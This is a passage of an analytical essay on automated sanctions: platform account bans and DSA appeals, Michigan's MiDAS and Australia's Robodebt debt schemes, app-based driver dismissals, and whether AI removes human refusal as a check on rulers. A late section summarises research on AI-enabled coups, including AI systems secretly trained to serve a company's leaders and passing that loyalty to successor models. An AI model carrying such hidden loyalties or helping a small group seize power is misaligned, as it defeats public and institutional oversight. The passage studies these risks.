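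On 28 November, a developer called Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to verify his identity for its AI coding app, Antigravity. Millions of people saw the post, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised a fix. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Noah had his account back within a day. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. The quick correction is weak evidence of how Google handles ordinary appeals because, as Sharma points out, most people have only the appeal form.

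The incident also showed how much a single sanction can affect. A Google account can hold someone's email and photos, and they may need it to reset passwords on other sites. Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained the same weekend that a freeze on his Google payments account had stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. In response to the wider worry, Google said that users who break its rules for Gemini or Antigravity normally lose only that service, after a warning. It is also expanding text-message checks so that more people can unlock their own accounts. These checks can help show that the owner is back in control, but not whether a post broke a rule.

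More accurate detection would have prevented Discord's false matches and Noah's suspension, but it would not have helped Rodney, because Meta's software had apparently detected a real violation by someone using her account. She needed a reviewer who could consider her explanation and restore the account.

### What European law requires

On paper, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to such a reviewer. Three of its articles cover successive stages of a dispute.

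Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the decision can be challenged. A notice that names a policy but no post, like the one Hanson received, would probably not meet this requirement. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the DSA in 2025, and Notebookcheck reports that the most common complaint was that platforms restricted accounts, posts or services without explaining why.

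Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide a complaint by automated means alone. A fully automated rejection of Hanson's appeal would therefore have been illegal if her complaint fell under this article. But the law doesn't specify how closely staff must look, so a platform might satisfy its wording with an employee who approves a hundred automated rejections in an hour. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from the European Parliament, asks the Commission how it checks that platforms obey this rule.

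Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform bears most or all of the cost and must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision. By the second test, these bodies weaken combined control without ending it, because they are independent but cannot reverse the sanction. Users can still go to court, which is slower and more expensive.

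Platforms differ greatly in how often they follow the rulings. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, compared its recommendations with how platforms finally handled each case. In 2025, the two matched nearly 90 per cent of the time for TikTok and about 13 per cent of the time for Meta's platforms, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. People who complained about Meta got what they had asked for less than 7 per cent of the time. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so all have an interest in platforms taking disputes seriously.

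### How often reviewers side with users

Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms overturned about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally over two years. Outside bodies rule against platforms more often.

| Who decided | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems, first two years of the DSA | All contested decisions | About 30% |
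| User Rights, 2025 | All concluded proceedings | 84.4% |
| User Rights, 2025 | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | All cases in which it saw the content | 59% |
| The same | Posts the platform left up | 63% |
| The same | Posts the platform removed | 52% |
| The same | Suspended accounts | 35% |

The highest overturn rates partly reflect missing evidence. If a platform doesn't send the disputed post within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). Platforms lost 88 per cent of cases, including defaults, but most of those losses don't show whether the original decision was right. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reported that Appeals Centre Europe had overturned platforms' decisions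 in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 cases, but that figure also includes cases in which the platform had supplied nothing to review.

The 59 per cent figure mostly reflects complaints about too little enforcement rather than wrongful sanctions. More than 2,100 of the roughly 2,900 cases that the Appeals Centre could review concerned posts that someone had reported and the platform had left up. The 52 per cent figure for removed posts is more relevant to people whom a platform has punished.

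The share of disputed decisions that are overturned isn't an error rate for removals, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 2,000 of those removals are wrong. If 5 per cent of the wrongly punished users go to a dispute body, it receives 100 valid complaints. If one in a thousand of the other 98,000 users also complains, it receives 98 invalid ones. A perfect reviewer would then rule against the platform in 51 per cent of cases, although only 2 per cent of removals were wrong. The overturn rate can also understate errors, since people who don't know about the dispute body, or don't understand why they were punished, may never complain.

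For account bans, the platforms also affect which cases get judged. The Appeals Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes over suspended accounts but received enough material to judge fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post, while others sent only the user's profile text. If they sent the cases in which they had good evidence, they would have lost more than 35 per cent of the rest. If they sent whatever their poor records let them find, the figure may be about right for disputed bans. Either way, it comes from fewer than 150 cases and doesn't show what share of all bans are wrong.

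The Appeals Centre doesn't accept disputes over hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, so some of the worst cases never reach it. A European in Rodney's position, with a hacked account and an accusation of child exploitation, would have to look for another body or go to court. The Appeals Centre also takes 65 days on average to decide, which is a long time for a business that depends on one account.

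### Does automated removal work?

A platform could accept some mistakes if automatic removal made people behave better. The best causal evidence on whether it does comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), in which Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng (who worked at Meta) and Robert West studied 412 million Facebook comments.

The researchers relied on the fact that Facebook's software scores comments and acts on those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold have nearly identical scores, but Facebook is much more likely to remove the ones above it. If the people who wrote the two groups of comments later behave differently, the removals are probably the reason. This method is called a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity because crossing the threshold makes removal more likely but not certain.

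In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, including by other people in the thread. The author of the deleted comment also broke fewer rules afterwards. They commented less too, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer, so they seem to have learned to follow the rules rather than stop commenting. Hiding a comment had small effects that were not statistically significant.

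The study is good evidence that a mild automated sanction can deter people. But it measured rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook's systems later hid or deleted, so someone who learned to phrase insults in ways the software missed would look reformed. The method also reveals effects only for borderline comments near the threshold, and it can't show what happens after an outright ban. If deleting one comment is often enough, platforms have less need for permanent bans, which supports the Oversight Board's call for more intermediate penalties.

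### The argument from scale

Defenders of automation are right that no human workforce could make every first decision. Meta counted hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. If the total was only 200 billion and each piece took ten seconds to review, Meta would need about 1.4 million people working 400 hours each that quarter. Slow first decisions would also hurt people. The journalist with the bullseye over her face needed Meta to act sooner, and software might have found the threat before she did.

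Appeals are far less numerous. The 165 million decisions users contested under the DSA come to about 82 million a year across all the platforms covered. If each took a person five minutes, about 4,300 full-time reviewers could handle them. Difficult account bans would need longer, and more people would probably appeal if they expected a human answer. Spammers could also flood the system with automated appeals, so platforms would still need software to filter out the obvious ones. These are reasons to limit human review, which a platform could reserve for permanent bans of long-standing accounts. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they can ask for facts the software never had, such as who was logged in from Singapore.

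Scale also doesn't justify quick deletion. A platform can block a suspicious account within seconds and keep its photos, messages and followers in storage until someone has heard the appeal. This protects other users just as well and lets the platform restore everything if the ban was wrong.

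## Automatic penalties in welfare and at work

Welfare agencies in Michigan and Australia used software to notify recipients of debts, which the recipients then had to disprove. The agencies often began collecting before hearing an appeal, so some people lost money before anyone had looked at their side of the case.

### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. Several former claimants later sued, and a 2020 opinion in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how the system handled suspected fraud:

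1. MiDAS flagged a mismatch between a claimant's record and the wages an employer had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. The form didn't warn that silence would count as fraud.
3. If no answer came in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers had the same result, even from people who said they had not meant to give false information.
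4. It demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that sum. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If nobody appealed or paid, MiDAS had the claimant's tax refunds intercepted. If those didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent to deceive, and MiDAS had no way to establish it. Someone who accidentally misreported a week's pay might owe the agency a week's benefit, but the software could bill them for three times as much.

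Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency put a fraud questionnaire in her online account and emailed her to check the account. She didn't respond, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and hadn't read its letters, because she was no longer claiming anything. That was careless, but it is poor evidence of fraud. If honest and dishonest people are equally likely to ignore a website they no longer need, a failure to respond doesn't help identify who cheated.

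The agency's consultants had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. The consultants also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh.

### What the reviews found

Michigan's Auditor General examined MiDAS in February 2016. Judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Appealed cases are a poor guide to all cases, but the agency then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, which enforcers seldom do.

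In the first batch, it found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Most accounts of MiDAS quote this error rate. The full results appeared eight months later in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

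| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases, about one in fourteen of the total. If the agency had waited for people to complain, about 44,000 false findings would have stayed in its records as confirmed fraud, which shows how large the selective labels problem can be.

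Investigators seem to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. More than four in ten of the findings involving investigators still failed, and staff used the same decision rules as the software.

A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most reversed cases, people had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud, so the mistake was the penalty. In others, the agency had spread an employer's quarterly total evenly over the weeks, which made people appear to have worked while they were unemployed. That practice accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in one batch, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a few of these claimants may have committed fraud that no one could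 prove.

The agency refunded $20.8 million. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund $21M* reports that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

### Who gained, and who could stop it

The state kept the penalties. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a fund that received them grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Refunds came to much less than the fund's growth, so false accusations may explain only part of that growth. Still, the state profited from finding people guilty, as did the physicians who kept half of Thomas Bonham's fines.

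Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency had formally separated judging cases from collecting debts, but Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpaid benefits, had no power to halt a collection. When people called her staff to dispute a debt, the staff told them to hang up and call customer service. These details come from a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the Cahoo case.

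The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told the agency that federal rules didn't allow an automated system to make such findings. The director disputed this, saying her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit.

### What the courts decided

Unlike most people, Grant Bauserman appealed in time. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from him, and he protested through its website. It took his tax refund the following June, before anyone had properly considered the protest. In September it admitted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

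In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people in Bauserman's position could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a right. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people shared the money, according to their lawyers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. An earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the agency first took money before 9 March 2015, as the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) explains. Many of the people MiDAS accused in its first year therefore got nothing from the settlement.

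Cahoo's group did worse. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the group's claims. The court noted that the four remaining claimants had received notices, had 30 days to protest and could have gone through several levels of appeal before losing any money. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The court's account is the best defence of MiDAS, because it shows that independent review existed. But that review protected few people, since most never used it and Bauserman lost his refund while he was using it.

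In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to keep delaying collection while people appealed fraud findings, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). But in 2022 a judge ordered it to stop seizing money from people contesting demands to repay pandemic benefits, Michigan Public (2022) reported. More than 23,000 people joined the resulting settlement, with an average award of just over $1,400, according to the agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025). The disputes were mostly about overpayment rather than fraud, and by then the agency no longer let a computer decide who had committed fraud.

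### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia made a similar error with annual figures. From 2015, the scheme later known as Robodebt compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't seem to match and the recipient didn't explain why, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

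Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full A$600. But the software averages her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would cut her benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

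A man with the same yearly income claims benefits during the 13 fortnights when he is working, and hides his wages.

| | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Earned while claiming | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit received | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$7,800 |
| Debt found by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

Averaging pay produces the same debt for an honest claimant and a cheat, and lets the cheat keep A$1,950. It is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes, but many people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year have very uneven pay that year.

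Before Robodebt, officials who noticed a mismatch usually asked the employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the recipient had to find old payslips or bank statements, and debts could go back to the 2010–11 financial year. Whoever claims a debt must normally prove that it exists, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove it, so the government's claim succeeded if the evidence had disappeared. A recipient whose former employer had gone out of business might owe thousands because of a missing payslip, and the government could add a 10 per cent recovery fee.

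### Warnings that officials ignored

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the government would need new legislation to raise debts by averaging, according to The New Daily (2023). The government went ahead without it. In 2017, after a public outcry, a government lawyer felt pressure to write advice supporting the scheme. In 2018, the department received advice that was disastrous for the scheme and left that advice in draft.

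Recipients who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that numerous rulings rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, and the department could cancel one person's debt without appealing and keep averaging everyone else's income. Independent review of single cases can therefore leave a bad rule in place. The practice ended only through a Federal Court case, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

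A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). In the preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes described dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and how far officials went to please ministers who wanted savings (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

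The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 it agreed to repay the money with A$112 million in interest, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The second settlement followed an appeal by recipients who believed that evidence revealed since the first settlement had made that settlement unfair. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due to share the new compensation, which works out at roughly A$3,800 each.

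### Why simple software was enough

Neither scheme needed advanced AI. The federal court in Michigan said MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. A better model could not have corrected that calculation from tax records alone, because the man and the woman in the example have identical records. Either an AI system or a clerk could have been used to request the weeks they worked from their employers.

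The cause was mostly the rules that people wrote for the software. Both agencies treated a missing reply as proof and started collection automatically. Officials with paper forms could have done the same more slowly, though some would probably have balked. Automation mattered because it removed these officials from most cases and made each extra accusation take little extra work. Today's AI could prevent some errors by reading a claimant's explanation or spotting an implausible debt. But if an agency still treated a missing reply as guilt, it could also produce false debts faster and explain them more convincingly.

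### The governments' case

People do defraud benefit systems, and weak enforcement also causes harm. Michigan paid more than $245 million to ineligible people, some of them in prison, between January 2020 and October 2022, according to an audit described in Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The state's unemployment agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, Bridge Michigan reports. An agency that takes months to check each claim also delays money for people who can't pay their rent.

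Cost is a reasonable argument for automating small recoveries. If a case takes staff two hours at $50 an hour, pursuing an $80 overpayment loses money. But an agency can write off such debts or politely request repayment, without presuming fraud and adding a penalty. Robodebt also shows that a forecast of savings can be very misleading if it leaves out mistakes. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

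Governments also argue that software treats everyone equally, whereas one official may forgive what another would punish. The Michigan consultants' complaint about reluctant staff suggests that this concern was real. But a uniform rule can still be unfair if its assumptions are wrong for some people. Averaging applied the same formula to everyone, which hardly affected people with steady wages but produced false debts for those with irregular work.

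### Taking money straight from a bank account

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions order a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account without first going to court. The power is meant for people who no longer receive benefits and can afford to repay but refuse to. Officials must look at the person's bank statements before making an order, give notice and consider any objections. The debtor can ask for a review and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

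These safeguards are much better than MiDAS's, but they mainly test whether someone can pay. Recent bank statements won't show whether the department calculated an old debt correctly. The woman in the averaging example might now have a good job and plenty of savings and still owe nothing.

The Act also requires banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as too much in savings. Ministers said staff would investigate these matches before changing anyone's benefits. This will protect people only if staff have time to check the matches and reject the wrong ones.

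Britain's tax authority has a similar power under a 2015 law and began using it again in 2025 after a long pause. It must first meet the debtor in person, and it must leave at least £5,000 in their accounts. The bank then holds the money for 30 days, so the debtor can't spend it but has a chance to object before the state receives it. The debtor can also appeal to a county court.

### Dismissal by software

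Companies that find work for drivers and couriers through an app can also accuse a worker of fraud and cut off their income on the same day. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers, mostly from Britain, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers sued in the Netherlands because both companies handled drivers' data there.

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that seriously affect someone if software makes them without meaningful human involvement. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that a team in Kraków had reviewed the evidence. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court considered the reviewers' role little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that they had enough knowledge or influence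 to change the result, and they hadn't spoken to the drivers.

The lower court had found that Ola's software also imposed a smaller sanction, docking drivers' pay for trips it classified as invalid, with no person involved. The appeal court required Ola to explain more of its system, including the scores it used to estimate how likely each driver was to commit fraud. Both companies had argued that such explanations could reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Those risks are real, but drivers need to know what they are accused of before they can contest it.

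Uber still maintained that people had made the decisions, and said the ruling concerned only a few drivers. Although they had won, two of the drivers had to go back to court to learn why they had lost their work. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros for failing to give them the explanation they were due.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would have settled much of the Uber dispute. It covers self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets platforms use software to ban social media users and requires staff involvement only if the user complains. Under the Directive, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two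 weeks. If the decision broke the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have the training and authority to override it, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. This addresses the weakness in Uber's Kraków team and in the Michigan consultants' plan, where disagreeing with the computer meant extra work. Inspectors would still have to check how often reviewers override the software. The reviewers also still work for the platform, so a driver who wants an independent review has to go to court or to a regulator.

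EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The European Commission usually sends formal letters to late governments about two months after a deadline, so a reliable count of which countries met this one is unlikely before early 2027. Workers can't normally enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. In a country that is late, a driver whose account is closed must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and may have to prove that the person who approved the closure did not actually review it.

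## Human refusal as a limit on power, and what changes when machines enforce

A reviewer who overrides faulty software can save one driver's job, while soldiers, police officers and civil servants can stop a government from carrying out an order if enough of them refuse. This limit on power doesn't depend on courts or a constitutional separation of powers, and it has sometimes worked where both had failed. Several writers fear that AI will remove this limit.

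Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. Rulers who expect refusals give fewer abusive orders.
4. AI can do the work of the people who might refuse.
5. A ruler who uses AI instead therefore has one less reason for restraint.

Each premise may be only partly true. If soldiers hardly ever refuse, replacing them changes little. If AI can replace the clerks who compile arrest lists but not the police who make the arrests, the police can still refuse.

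### Why even autocrats have to keep promises

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains the first premise with a model of a ruler who has to fight off rivals. The ruler relies on captains, who bring troops into battle in return for a share of the taxes. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep their share, and captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

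A captain will fight only for a yearly income *y* of at least

$$y \ge \frac{c(\delta + \lambda)}{p}$$

where *c* is what a battle costs the captain, λ is the average number of challenges a year, δ is the yearly rate at which people discount future income, and *p* is the chance of winning. Suppose a challenger appears every five years on average, people discount future income by 5 per cent a year, a battle costs each captain 100, and the two sides are equally strong. Each captain then needs 50 a year.

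If the ruler collects 1,000 a year and pays six captains, he keeps 700 a year until he loses a battle, an income worth about 4,667 to him today. If he stops paying, he keeps all 1,000 but loses to the next challenger, so his income is worth only 4,000 today. He therefore pays, as long as cheating one captain would lose him the support of all six. Myerson concludes that a strong ruler needs a court or council where supporters learn how he treats each of them and can remove him from power if he cheats. A ruler without one can recruit only limited support, because his promises are worth less.

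Myerson's model doesn't include AI, but if machines fought as well as the six captains and cost nothing to run, the ruler's position would be worth about 6,667, and he would not need a court that could remove him.

The model supports a narrower restraint than the argument needs, because the captains are protecting their own pay. A ruler who treats them well can rob everyone else with their help. To protect the public, the people who carry out orders have to object to what the orders do to others.

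### How often people refuse

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police changed sides, and Chenoweth and Stephan argue that they do so more readily when the crowd is unarmed. In the Philippines in 1986, troops sent to crush a mutiny stopped in front of civilians blocking the road, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days.

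These figures probably overstate the effect of refusal, because soldiers also change sides when they think the government is about to fall. Chenoweth has since found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, so governments may have learned to cope with them.

People have also often obeyed. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a court martial sent him to prison for five years, and his troops marched on the city under other officers. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland told about 500 men to kill the Jews of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at first, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10 to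 20 per cent of the men assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it. Peacetime officials can be just as compliant, like those who kept Robodebt running for years.

In experiments in the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 of 40 continued to the maximum. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 continued. But when the volunteers only had to help while someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Refusal seems to spread once somebody starts it, and it becomes rarer when the work is divided so that people only help, as in most jobs in a large bureaucracy.

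The third premise is the hardest to test, because an order a ruler was afraid to give leaves no record. The closest evidence comes from cases such as Leipzig in October 1989, where East German officials had assembled police and soldiers but let about 70,000 people march. Some members of the workers' militia had failed to report for duty. The officials may have feared more refusals, but the size of the crowd and the lack of clear orders from Berlin also mattered.

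### Taking power without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state. A president could press the armed forces to buy autonomous weapons that follow all presidential orders, even illegal ones. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve the company's leaders, and those systems could pass the same loyalty on to the models they help build, including military ones. A few officials or executives might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into an army's robots.

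The plotters wouldn't need to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped in the coup, which Myerson's ruler could never safely do.

Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems much more capable than those of April 2025, ones that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. Those copies could fill many analyst and planner roles, but replacing soldiers and police would also require robots that can search a house or hold a street.

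AI will probably replace some of the people who enforce orders long before it replaces all of them. Software can already identify a face in a crowd, but a person still has to make the arrest. Partial replacement may also make the remaining officers less likely to refuse, if those who only collect the people on a computer's list feel as little responsibility as the participants in Milgram's obedience experiments who assisted while someone else gave the shocks.

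### A state that no longer needs its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a coup or a sudden leap in technology. They argue that people influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work and thinking on which every institution depends. Even cruel regimes have needed human labour, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

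If companies and agencies gradually replace people with cheaper AI, this second kind of influence disappears. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer taxes. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

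They also acknowledge that the influence people have through their work is hard to recognise, because we have never seen what happens without it. Some partial comparisons are less bleak than their forecast. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies treat them well because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and remained one after oil made the state less dependent on ordinary taxes. Many other oil states are autocracies, so strong institutions may have to exist before the money arrives. But the governments in all these places still needed people to run their police and ministries.

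### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government. The paper examines whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities suppress unrest, and whether the resulting contracts help the companies that make it. If both are true, the government and the industry strengthen each other.

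The researchers counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database of events extracted from news reports. They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that produce facial recognition. Police and other security agencies made 28,023 of these purchases.

The study tested whether unrest leads security agencies to buy AI by comparing each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), the agencies' AI purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were mostly reacting to it.

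Something else, such as a local economic boom, might still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. An algorithm picked from 18 weather measures the combinations that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers estimated a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted. That estimate depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

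Measuring whether the technology works was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The economists instead tested whether weather that favours unrest led to less unrest where police already owned more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras weakened it by at least half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect.

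The companies benefited as well. In the two years after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with high recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. These companies were also roughly three times as likely to start exporting, though exports were rare. There was no sign that competitors without contracts were harmed.

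### How far the Chinese evidence goes

Unlike the weather, the amount of police AI a prefecture has is not close to random. A prefecture that buys facial recognition may also recruit informants or train its officers better. Beraja and colleagues checked for this using facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, which had no significant effect on unrest. Allowing for past police hiring also hardly changed their result. These are sensible checks, but the estimates are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the difference between police AI and other public AI could be due to chance.

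The count of unrest relies on news reports, and censors might suppress more of them in places with more surveillance. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship probably doesn't explain the results. The evidence on innovation also has a weakness. Firms with security contracts produced about 10 more products than firms that won other public contracts in equally restless places. The difference fell to about 4, and was no longer statistically significant, when the economists controlled for the size of the firm and the contract. They argue that this adjustment may go too far, because bigger contracts are one way the government helps firms innovate.

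Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. They also have no data on whether officers refused orders, so their results bear on the refusal argument only indirectly. But they found that a year after buying the technology, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the recruits had desk jobs instead of patrolling, which fits the fourth premise well.

The results also suggest that a state could avoid refusal without using robots. Soldiers tend to change sides when they face a large crowd of ordinary people. If facial recognition lets the police find organisers early and frighten others into staying at home, no such crowd forms, and an entirely human army never receives an order it might refuse.

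### Evidence from other countries

In a follow-up paper, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the importers' institutions. The pattern matches the results from China, but a government that is already becoming more repressive would also buy more surveillance, so the imports may be a result of the decline.

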